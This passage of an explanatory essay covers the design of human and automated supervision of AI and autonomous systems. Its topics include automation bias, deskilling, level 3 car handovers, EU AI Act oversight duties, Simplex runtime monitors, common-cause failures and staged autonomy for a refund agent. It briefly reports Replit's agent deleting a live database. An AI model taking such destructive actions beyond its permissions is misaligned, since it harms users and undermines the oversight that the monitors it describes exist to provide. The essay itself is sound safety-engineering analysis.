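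A supervisor can also read a wrong answer carefully and still accept it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI. Doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in how AI works. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weaker designs, so it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

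Software users may do worse still. In the Anthropic experiment described in the previous section, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With a catch rate that low, supervision is enough only if the system's failure rate is no more than 16% above the tolerable rate, which means the system must be almost good enough to work alone.

People can also fail to benefit from a machine that is right. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor with access to an accurate model will be as accurate as the model. The trial doesn't show that the model should diagnose patients alone, because written cases leave out much of a doctor's work.

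### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A doctor who supervises a diagnostic system has to be able to find what it misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether doctors keep this ability. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

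The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, that figure was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for factors such as the patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower.

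The study compared two periods and didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI, so something else may have changed between the periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors seem to have missed mostly less serious growths.

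A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of similar software. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after it was removed. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. The confidence interval for that change makes a 31% fall in the odds of finding such a polyp unlikely.

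The results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so their figures wouldn't show a decline limited to finding those. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without the software. A doctor who relies on its markers one day may search less carefully without them the next, even with no lasting loss of skill. On the current evidence, a loss of skill is possible but not inevitable, and a hospital can check for it by measuring how well its doctors do without the software. The retailer can check its clerks by giving them some complaints without drafts.

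### Handing over at SAE level 3

Sifakis and Harel's objection to level 3 cars concerns the moment when control passes to the driver, whether the autopilot asks for help or the driver overrides it. If the driver notices a problem first and takes over, the car has to be in a state that the driver can control immediately. For example, a driver who switches the autopilot off halfway through a fast bend has to steer correctly at once.

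Calling the level 3 driver's role supervision makes it sound like the operator's job in Tempe, but a level 3 driver only has to respond when the car asks. This avoids the impossible task of watching a reliable machine for hours, but leaves the driver less prepared to respond. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a research review, found that drivers who did other things were less aware of the situation than in manual driving.

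Level 2 still has this problem, because the driver has to keep watching while the car steers. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that research on driver behavior is mixed, but some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

Manufacturers reply that a level 3 car gives its driver time to take over and doesn't depend on the driver responding. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, the car must check that the driver is available, and after requesting a takeover it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. Mercedes-Benz at first limited its level 3 system to motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A car travels 167 metres in ten seconds at that speed, compared with 361 metres at 130 kilometres an hour.

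A ten-second warning works well for problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the stretch of road where the system may operate. It doesn't help when the car fails to recognise a danger. The system in Tempe registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds beforehand, so it could not have given ten seconds' warning. A level 3 driver who is reading won't notice such an error either. Between requests to take over, a level 3 car therefore has to drive as reliably as a level 4 car in the same conditions.

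The record so far is a weak test of the manufacturers' claim that handovers are safe. Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022, and its early use was in slow motorway traffic, where serious crashes are rare whoever is driving. To show that handovers are safe, manufacturers would need to report how often drivers responded in time and compare the crash rate with that of human drivers in the same traffic. Even a good record in traffic jams would be little evidence that handovers are safe at 130 kilometres an hour.

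### When supervision works

Supervision is most likely to work when decisions can wait. Bainbridge thought an operator could safely shut down a process by hand if there were several minutes to work out what was happening. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response has to deal with it. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the process. Refunds can easily wait a day, so the retailer can give its clerks as much time as it is willing to pay for.

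The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the system. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary can't tell that it left out a sentence of the complaint, so the retailer should show the original message, the photographs and the order next to the draft. Clerks would be more independent still if they decided each case before seeing the agent's answer, but then the agent would save little work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. The retailer could have clerks decide first in a sample of cases.

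Frequent practice keeps the supervisor's skills up to date. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator. She pointed out that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, since they rarely have to step in.

Supervisors also need enough time to review each case. The retailer handles about 400 refunds per working day. One clerk reviewing them all in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, barely enough to open the order and read the complaint. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take more than eight clerks.

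Breast screening meets most of these conditions. The radiologist can examine the images directly, doesn't have to respond within seconds and gets regular practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two people read each set of images. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, though it didn't measure how often they corrected the AI.

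The retailer can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting errors among the real drafts. By the 3/*p* rule, a clerk who catches all 60 planted errors probably misses fewer than 5%, which would meet the 95% requirement for damaged goods. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because an extra zero is much easier to spot than a refund for a scratch that was already in the product photograph. The retailer should also include unusual drafts that are correct, to find out how often clerks reject them.

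Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The retailer can reduce this loss of trust by telling clerks about each planted error as soon as they have dealt with it. But planted errors also make clerks more watchful, so the measured catch rate may hold only as long as the retailer keeps planting errors.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

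Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, detect when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Supervisors must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

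These duties cover much of what a supervisor needs, but they are less specific than the conditions under which supervision works:

| Condition | What the AI Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decisions | A way to intervene or stop the system safely | How much time the supervisor must have |
| Independent information | The means to interpret the output and detect malfunctions | Whether the supervisor must see the original evidence |
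| Frequent practice | Competence and training | Whether the supervisor must regularly work without the system |
| Few cases | Oversight suited to the risk and context, with the necessary support | How many cases one person may supervise |

Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because a general law can't sensibly set the same number of cases for exam marking and border control. The larger weakness is that Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure what share of errors supervisors catch. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and warn everyone about automation bias without knowing whether its supervisors catch 90% of errors or 30%. In the physician trial, trained physicians still followed wrong advice, which suggests that awareness of the bias is a poor substitute for measuring it.

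Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. With some exceptions for policing, migration and border control, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 90% of false matches and their errors are independent, 1% will get past both. But some false matches may be convincing enough to fool anyone. If these make up 5% of all false matches, two people who each catch 90% overall will together let through slightly more than 5%, and a third person would hardly help.

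## Designing the system so that errors are caught or do less harm

When a supervisor can't bring the failure rate low enough, the owner can redesign the system. Some changes make it more trustworthy by stopping errors before they take effect. Others lower the criticality of the task, so that the same error does less harm. If the retailer adds code that blocks any refund larger than what the customer paid, fewer overpayments get through. If it holds every refund for a day, the agent makes as many errors as before, but the retailer can cancel the mistaken refunds it finds before the bank sends the money.

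The retailer can rely on a block only if it knows what share of bad refunds gets past it. A limit on total spending caps the loss however often the agent is wrong, so the retailer only has to be sure that the code enforcing the limit works.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A runtime monitor lets engineers use a controller that they can't verify. The arrangement has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes the next action.
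2. A trusted monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, checks whether the system would still be safe after that action.
3. A switch passes the action on if it is safe and disconnects the controller if it isn't.
4. A fallback, which is a simpler controller that engineers have also verified, takes over.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known version, called Simplex, in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved the slow program correct but can't verify the fast one. They run the fast one first, but allow it only to rearrange items, not to add, change or delete any. A checker then compares each item with the next. If the list is out of order, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the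 list instead.

The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Checking a million items takes just under a million comparisons, but sorting them with the slow program could take about 500 billion, so the system is quick only when the fast program works.

Checking a steering command is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the best one. Sha's monitor rejects a command only if the fallback might be unable to regain control afterwards, so it can let poor commands through. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one adapted from the 747, where it had worked for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

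The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the judgement of a patient in severe pain, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses.

In Sifakis and Harel's version, the monitor also returns control to the untrusted system once that system has recovered. They say that Simplex instead shuts the system down in a safe state, but that doesn't fit Sha's example of the 777, where the simpler controller keeps flying the aircraft. The right fallback depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a train usually can but an aircraft in the air can't.

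For the refund agent, the monitor can be ordinary code that checks that the order exists, that the refund doesn't exceed the payment and that nobody has refunded the order before. The fallback is to send the case to a clerk. Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback, so this code should run where the agent has no permission to change it.

### Leaving enough time to recover

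A monitor helps only if detecting the problem and recovering from it take less time than the hazard takes to cause harm. Suppose the agent stops approving refunds at 3 p.m. and the bank sends them at 5 p.m. If a program checks the approved refunds every hour and cancelling a payment takes up to 30 minutes, the retailer needs at most 90 minutes to catch and cancel a wrong refund, and it has at least 120. If the bank sends each payment immediately, only a check before the payment can help.

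The car in Tempe did not meet this condition, because its designers had made it delay emergency braking, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms.

For a car approaching an obstacle, the condition is easier to express as a distance. The monitor must detect the obstacle from farther away than the car's stopping distance. If the monitor can detect a low obstacle from 40 metres, and the car starts braking half a second later at 6 metres per second squared, the car can travel at up to about 69 kilometres an hour and still stop in time. If the monitor can detect the obstacle only from 20 metres, the limit is about 46 kilometres an hour.

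Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a monitor on a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. The distance sensor gave ten readings a second, so the rover travelled 30 centimetres between readings at its top speed of about 3 metres per second. The researchers drove it towards a wall at close to top speed, and the monitor stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

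The zones at the rover's sides were smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. This was considered safe because the network's normal output never exceeds 1 metre per second. At the sides, the monitor therefore relies partly on a limit built into the same network whose errors it is supposed to guard against.

### Results in aircraft and cars

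The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in F-16 fighters since 2014. It pulls the aircraft up when a crash into the ground is imminent, for example because the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. If that figure and the estimated share of F-16 pilot deaths caused by ground collisions are both right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of those pilots' deaths. Both organisations helped develop the system,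 and their counts leave out the crashes it failed to prevent. But each save is an aircraft that somebody judged would otherwise have crashed, which is more direct evidence than a simulation can provide.

Monitors for self-driving cars are at an earlier stage. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, tested two designs in a simulator. In both, a monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and brakes if the car's neural network has missed an obstacle. The newer design also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so that the monitor can tell whether an obstacle is in the car's path. The researchers made the car miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road, and ran each test ten times:

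| Test | No monitor | Earlier monitor | Monitor that also uses lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The earlier monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine out of ten runs where the obstacle was harmless. Adding lane information removed most of these stops, though the car still took about 15 seconds to complete the route instead of 10.5.

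None of the monitored cars completed the route when the obstacle was in their own lane, because each test ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the monitor gave the obstacle's position to a planner that could steer around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a collision would alone rule out only collision rates above about 26%. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the car will stop in time. The proof assumes that all sensors work, that the car stays below a calculated speed, and that the obstacle is stationary or at least not approaching, so it covers a broken-down truck on a motorway but not a child running into the road.

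### When one cause defeats both safeguards

A monitor appears to reduce the failure rate greatly. If a controller gives one dangerous command every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those commands, multiplying the two rates gives one failure every million hours.

This is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does. Suppose 5% of the dangerous commands have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as a dirty sensor that both use. These commands alone produce a failure every 20,000 hours, so the total rate is about fifty times higher than the multiplication gives. Improving the monitor so that it misses only one in a million of the other commands would reduce the total only from 51 failures per million hours to 50, while halving the share of common causes would roughly halve it.

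Engineers call it a common-cause failure when the same fault disables both a system and its backup. In the simplest case, the backup is a copy of the original. In December 2014 a hidden software fault shut down a server that British air traffic controllers relied on. Its backup ran identical software and shut down too, disrupting up to 1,900 flights.

One possible remedy is to write the backup separately, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

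Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them, although by chance the two would probably not have shared any failures.

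The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones.

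Supporters of separately written versions criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism was inaccurate. The experiment does have limits, since most of the students had little professional experience, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and all of them solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the multiplication suggests, not that they are useless. Two programs that fail on the same input may also give different wrong answers, in which case comparing the answers would reveal an error.

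Some systems only need to detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling in the Gothenburg area of Sweden, where two programs calculated each result and the signals turned red if the results differed. A difference didn't show which program was right, but the trains could stop while somebody found out.

The idea has become attractive again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. But versions from one model probably share more misconceptions than the programs written by 27 students did. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers develop software would do little to reduce shared failures, and rewording the prompt to the same model looks like a minor difference.

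Sha puts less weight on making the versions different. According to Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which summarise the 2001 paper, a core simple enough to be reliable matters most. Engineers can then verify the monitor and the fallback instead of hoping they won't fail at the same time as the controller, which removes many shared mistakes. But the checker and the system it checks can still share a faulty input. If the refund agent and its checking code both read the price from the same faulty order record, both will accept the wrong amount, so the retailer should have the code read what the customer paid from the bank's records.

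### Combining learned and model-based parts

In the hybrid design that Sifakis favours, neural networks handle only perception. He and Harel divide the decisions, which conventional software makes, into three levels:

- Short-term goals, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles, are the easiest to define mathematically, and engineers can often meet them with established control methods.
- Medium-term goals, such as overtaking or crossing an intersection, are the hardest, because the car has to stay safe while other road users behave unpredictably.
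- Long-term goals, such as reaching the destination, have looser requirements and deadlines.

Engineers can then prove that the collision-avoidance software is correct, assuming the networks are. The proof might show that the car will stop for any pedestrian the networks locate correctly. It wouldn't cover pedestrians the networks fail to detect, so most of the remaining risk would be in perception. Sifakis describes the hybrid as a compromise between the performance of learned systems and the trustworthiness of conventional ones.

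Bansal and colleagues mix the two more closely, because their newer monitor uses lane positions from a neural network. Safety standards normally forbid safety components from using such unverified information. They prove that using this information does no harm when the network has missed an obstacle but has the lanes right. If the network also has the lanes wrong, the new monitor can be worse than the old one.

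Suppose that a missed obstacle leads to a crash 80% of the time if nothing intervenes, that wrong lane positions do so 10% of the time, and that they mislead the new monitor half the time. Their formulas then give these chances of a crash:

| Design | Obstacle missed, lanes right | Obstacle missed, lanes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 80% | 82% |
| Earlier monitor | 0% | 10% |
| Monitor that also uses lanes | 0% | 46% |

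The researchers accept this because wrong lane positions are dangerous with or without a monitor, so neither design guarantees safety in that case. They call lane detection and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test car, one network did both tasks using the same sensors. Low sun or heavy rain could cause errors in both at once, so the cases in the second column may be more common than they would be if the errors were independent.

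### False alarms and the definition of "safe"

A monitor that stops the system unnecessarily can also cause harm. If the controller that gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours has a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, about ten out of eleven stops are unnecessary. If one sudden stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end crash, false alarms cause one crash every million hours, which is as often as the monitor would miss a dangerous command if its failures were independent. The Air Force's Air Combat Command therefore says that the F-16 system should activate only when it has to.

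Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases misses or delays the response. A better sensor, or extra information such as lane positions, can improve both. Otherwise the designer has to choose between them based on how harmful a stop is. An unnecessary stop costs the retailer $5 for a clerk's time, so its monitor can be very sensitive.

The designer also has to define "safe" precisely enough for a program to check. Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic light, which must turn red after yellow. Nobody can write out every such rule for a system in a changing environment, so they propose training a model on simulated examples of correct and incorrect behaviour and using it as the monitor. This monitor can check behaviour that nobody can put into a formula, but it is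 a learned component too and can be wrong in situations unlike its examples.

Even a precise definition doesn't protect anything it leaves out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most driving monitors check for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For example, a delivery robot could avoid every obstacle and still run out of power before reaching the customer.

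Where code can't check the real requirement, such as whether a parcel is missing, the retailer could have it check a substitute. It might have a clerk review any customer's third report of a missing parcel in a year. That rule would catch some fraud, but it would also flag honest people who live in buildings where thieves steal parcels.

### Limiting the harm that an error can do

Designers can lower criticality without knowing which error will occur, for example by limiting a car's speed. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car has 64% less kinetic energy than at 50, so a collision is much less likely to kill. With the braking figures used earlier, the car also stops in 10 metres instead of 23, so it has fewer collisions. However, the journey takes longer.

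A spending limit does the same for money, but a limit on each payment isn't enough. An agent that may pay up to $50 at a time could make 10,000 wrong payments in a night and lose $500,000. If the retailer's 400 or so daily refunds average $30, they come to $12,000, so a daily limit of $20,000 leaves room for busy days. If somebody reviews the payments every morning, the agent can lose at most $20,000 before a person notices. With a weekly review, it could lose $140,000. The limit will also block legitimate refunds after Christmas, when many people return presents, unless the retailer raises it in advance.

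Designers can make many actions reversible. The retailer can hold payments for a day, mark records as deleted but keep them for a month, and store backups where the agent can't reach them. These measures help only if somebody discovers the error in time. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so a one-day hold without a check would delay every payment but catch few overpayments. For missing parcels, a three-day hold might be better, because the carrier's records will often show by then that the parcel has arrived.

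Before changing many records at once, the agent can do a trial run that lists the changes without making them. Suppose the retailer asks it to remove inactive customer accounts and expects about 200. If the trial run lists 48,000, ordinary code can stop the job. A trial run is less useful when the number looks right but the accounts are wrong, so somebody should also inspect a sample.

Developers can also give an agent separate test data during development, as Replit did after its agent deleted a live database. A copy of the real database still contains real names and addresses, which the agent could send to the wrong place. Invented customer records are safer but make the tests less realistic.

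### Narrower operating domains and driverless metros

A narrower operating domain helps only if the system stays inside it. Al-Refai and colleagues note that the car safety standard ISO 21448 emphasises defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it and triggering a fallback. Detection is much easier for some boundaries than for others. Code can tell whether an order is under $50, but deciding whether a customer is threatening legal action requires judgement, and the agent may get it wrong. Designers should prefer boundaries that simple code or a simple sensor can check.

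Driverless metros show that a closed environment can make autonomy workable even when the stakes are high. A collision between two full trains could kill hundreds of people, yet line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Its builder, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, a form of formal verification. The engineers reported finding no errors in the roughly 86,000 lines of code after the proofs.

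They could state the requirements mathematically because a train has so few options. The automated shuttle in Sifakis's comparison only needs to sense its distance from the next stop and to stop, accelerate or decelerate. A metro train needs more information, including where the other trains are, but all of them move along known tracks. The rule that a train must always be able to stop before it reaches the one ahead can be written as a formula.

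Tunnels and platform doors help keep people off the track. The doors open only when a train is standing behind them, so the software driving the train only has to check that they are closed, which a simple sensor can detect, rather than recognise a child who has fallen onto the track. If something fails, the train can normally stop, and the signalling system keeps other trains away.

The criticality of running a metro is still very high, but the closed environment lets engineers achieve and demonstrate greater trustworthiness. The success of metros is therefore weak evidence about how autonomous cars would do on ordinary streets, where no doors separate the traffic from pedestrians. Sifakis and Harel expect autonomous vehicles to come first to partly closed settings, such as groups of trucks driving close together on motorways. They add that operators can install extra equipment in these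 places to help vehicles perceive their surroundings.

Closing an environment costs money and creates new hazards. To convert line 1, which dates from 1900, to driverless trains, the Paris operator had to install platform doors in its stations, and it did not finish the conversion until 2012. Passengers can get trapped between the doors and the train, so designers have to keep the gap small or put sensors in it. Vancouver's driverless trains have run since 1985 mostly without platform doors, using sensors that detect when someone enters the track. This system is cheaper to build, but a false alarm stops the trains.

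The retailer can close part of its environment too. It can offer a button for parcels that haven't arrived, so that customers with this problem don't have to write a complaint that a language model could misread. Ordinary code can then look up the order and the carrier's record, and pay the refund if the carrier confirms the loss. Customers whose carrier says it delivered the parcel will still have to write to the agent or a clerk.

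## Widening and withdrawing autonomy in operation

The retailer now wants its agent to decide damaged-goods claims without a clerk. It receives about 2,500 of these claims a month but has tested the agent on only 3,000, so each month of operation could produce almost as much evidence as the whole test. The retailer can use this evidence to increase or reduce the agent's autonomy.

### Stages and the conditions for moving between them

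The retailer can begin with a small part of the job under close review. It first defines a severe error, such as sending one customer's address to another or paying the same fraudster repeatedly. Suppose it will tolerate one in 1,000 claims. It then writes down the stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What clerks review | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts every decision | Every draft, before payment | No severe error in 1,000 drafts |
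| 2 | Pays claims under $50 | Every payment, the next day | No severe error in 3,000 payments |
| 3 | Pays claims under $200 | A random 10% of payments | None: this is the last stage |

The conditions are based on the number of reviewed claims rather than elapsed time, because three months without reported problems are weak evidence if few claims came in or nobody checked them. In stage 3, clerks see at most 250 claims a month, so reviewing 3,000 takes at least a year, compared with about five weeks if they reviewed every claim. The retailer should therefore collect most of its evidence before it starts sampling.

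Severe errors are too rare to be the only warning. If they happen in 1 claim in 5,000, the retailer sees one every two months and could take more than a year to notice that the rate has doubled. It can react sooner by counting events that tend to precede harm, such as payments that its monitor blocks. If the monitor normally blocks 25 payments a month, the retailer could set an alarm at 40. The alarm would go off in about 0.3% of ordinary months and about 93% of months with twice the usual rate. A sudden fall in blocked payments also deserves attention, because the monitor may have stopped working.

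The retailer also needs a rule for reducing the agent's autonomy, covering who may do it, what triggers it and which stage the agent returns to. For example, any clerk could return the agent to stage 1 after a severe error, without waiting for a manager or an explanation of the cause. Returning to stage 1 is possible only if the retailer has kept enough clerks to review the claims. Reviewing 30,000 claims a year at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs.

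### What a month of results can show

By the 3/*p* rule, *n* reviewed claims without a severe error put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. Each error raises the bound:

| Severe errors seen | Upper bound | Bound after 3,000 claims | Claims needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/*n* | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6 in 1,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1 in 1,000 | 6,300 |

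If the agent makes one severe error in stage 2, the retailer might extend the stage to 4,700 claims and promote the agent if it makes no more severe errors. An agent exactly at the limit would then reach stage 3 almost 8% of the time instead of 5%. The retailer can accept this if it decides on the extension before stage 2 begins.

A single error is stronger evidence that an agent fails to meet the limit on its failure rate when that limit is stricter. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, even an agent much better than the retailer requires can easily make an error in 3,000 claims. But an agent that met a limit of 1 in 100,000 would have at most a 3% chance of making an error in that many claims, so a single error would be strong evidence that the agent didn't meet the limit.

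Reducing autonomy after one error is sensible in both cases, because software tends to repeat an error whenever the same situation returns. If a fraudster has found a phrase that works on the agent, waiting for a second case could be expensive. The retailer can restore the agent's autonomy quickly if it finds that the cause was harmless or is already gone.

### When the software changes

These results describe the version of the agent that produced them. An update may correct one error and introduce another. Rabanser and colleagues point out that improving a system's capability does not automatically improve its reliability, so a better model doesn't remove this problem.

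Suppose the retailer has 3,000 claims without a severe error and then installs an update. If it judges that half of the earlier evidence still counts, it has the equivalent of 1,500 claims, and the upper bound doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. To inform that judgement, the retailer can run old claims through both versions and see how often their decisions differ, although versions that agree on old claims may still differ on a rare new one.

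Frequent updates limit how much evidence the retailer can ever collect. If it updates monthly and keeps half of the earlier evidence each time, it has at most 2,500 + 1,250 + 625 and so on, which never exceeds 5,000 claims. The table assumes that clerks review every claim and find no severe errors:

| Updates | Earlier evidence that still counts | Most evidence possible | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
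| Monthly | Half | 5,000 claims | 6 in 10,000 |
| Every three months | Half | 15,000 claims | 2 in 10,000 |
| Monthly | 90% | 25,000 claims | 1.2 in 10,000 |

A system that changes every month can therefore run for ten years without producing enough evidence that its failure rate is very low. This supports Sifakis's objection to monthly updates of critical software better than aircraft industry tradition does, but it doesn't justify leaving a known dangerous fault in place.

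Developers often want to drop a failure from the record once they have fixed its cause, while keeping all the successes. That makes the new version look better than the evidence supports, because the fix may not work and the old successes came from different software. If the retailer discounts the old version's successes by half, it should discount that version's failures by no more than half until the new version has its own record.

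#### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-based devices in December 2024.

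For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test scans and the lowest acceptable detection rate. A version that fails the test can't go into use under the plan. A change that gives the program a new medical purpose normally needs a separate application.

This is a good compromise when a test can measure what matters. It works less well for rare errors, which a few hundred scans are unlikely to reveal. A manufacturer can also make the test less reliable by repeating it. If an unfit version has a 5% chance of passing and the manufacturer tries twenty unfit versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

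Rules for updating car software over the internet differ between countries. Under United Nations Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved, and get a new or extended approval if it does. If an update fails to install, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the road safety agency doesn't approve updates beforehand. It can require a recall afterwards, which the manufacturer may carry out through another update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars with a software update to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers.

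Updates over the internet spread mistakes as quickly as corrections. Suppose an update causes one crash every 100,000 miles, and 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day. If every car receives the update at once, there will be about 30 crashes on the first day. If the manufacturer sends it to 1% of the cars first, there will be about one crash every three days, and the manufacturer has a chance to stop the rollout before the other cars receive it.

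### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a staged trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, a decision the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The software can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and passes unclear cases to a doctor.

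| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report to the state monthly and disclose any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time. The plan also includes some useful early warnings, such as how often pharmacists ask for a doctor's review. But it sets no pass marks, such as the rate of agreement with doctors that would justify moving to phase 2.

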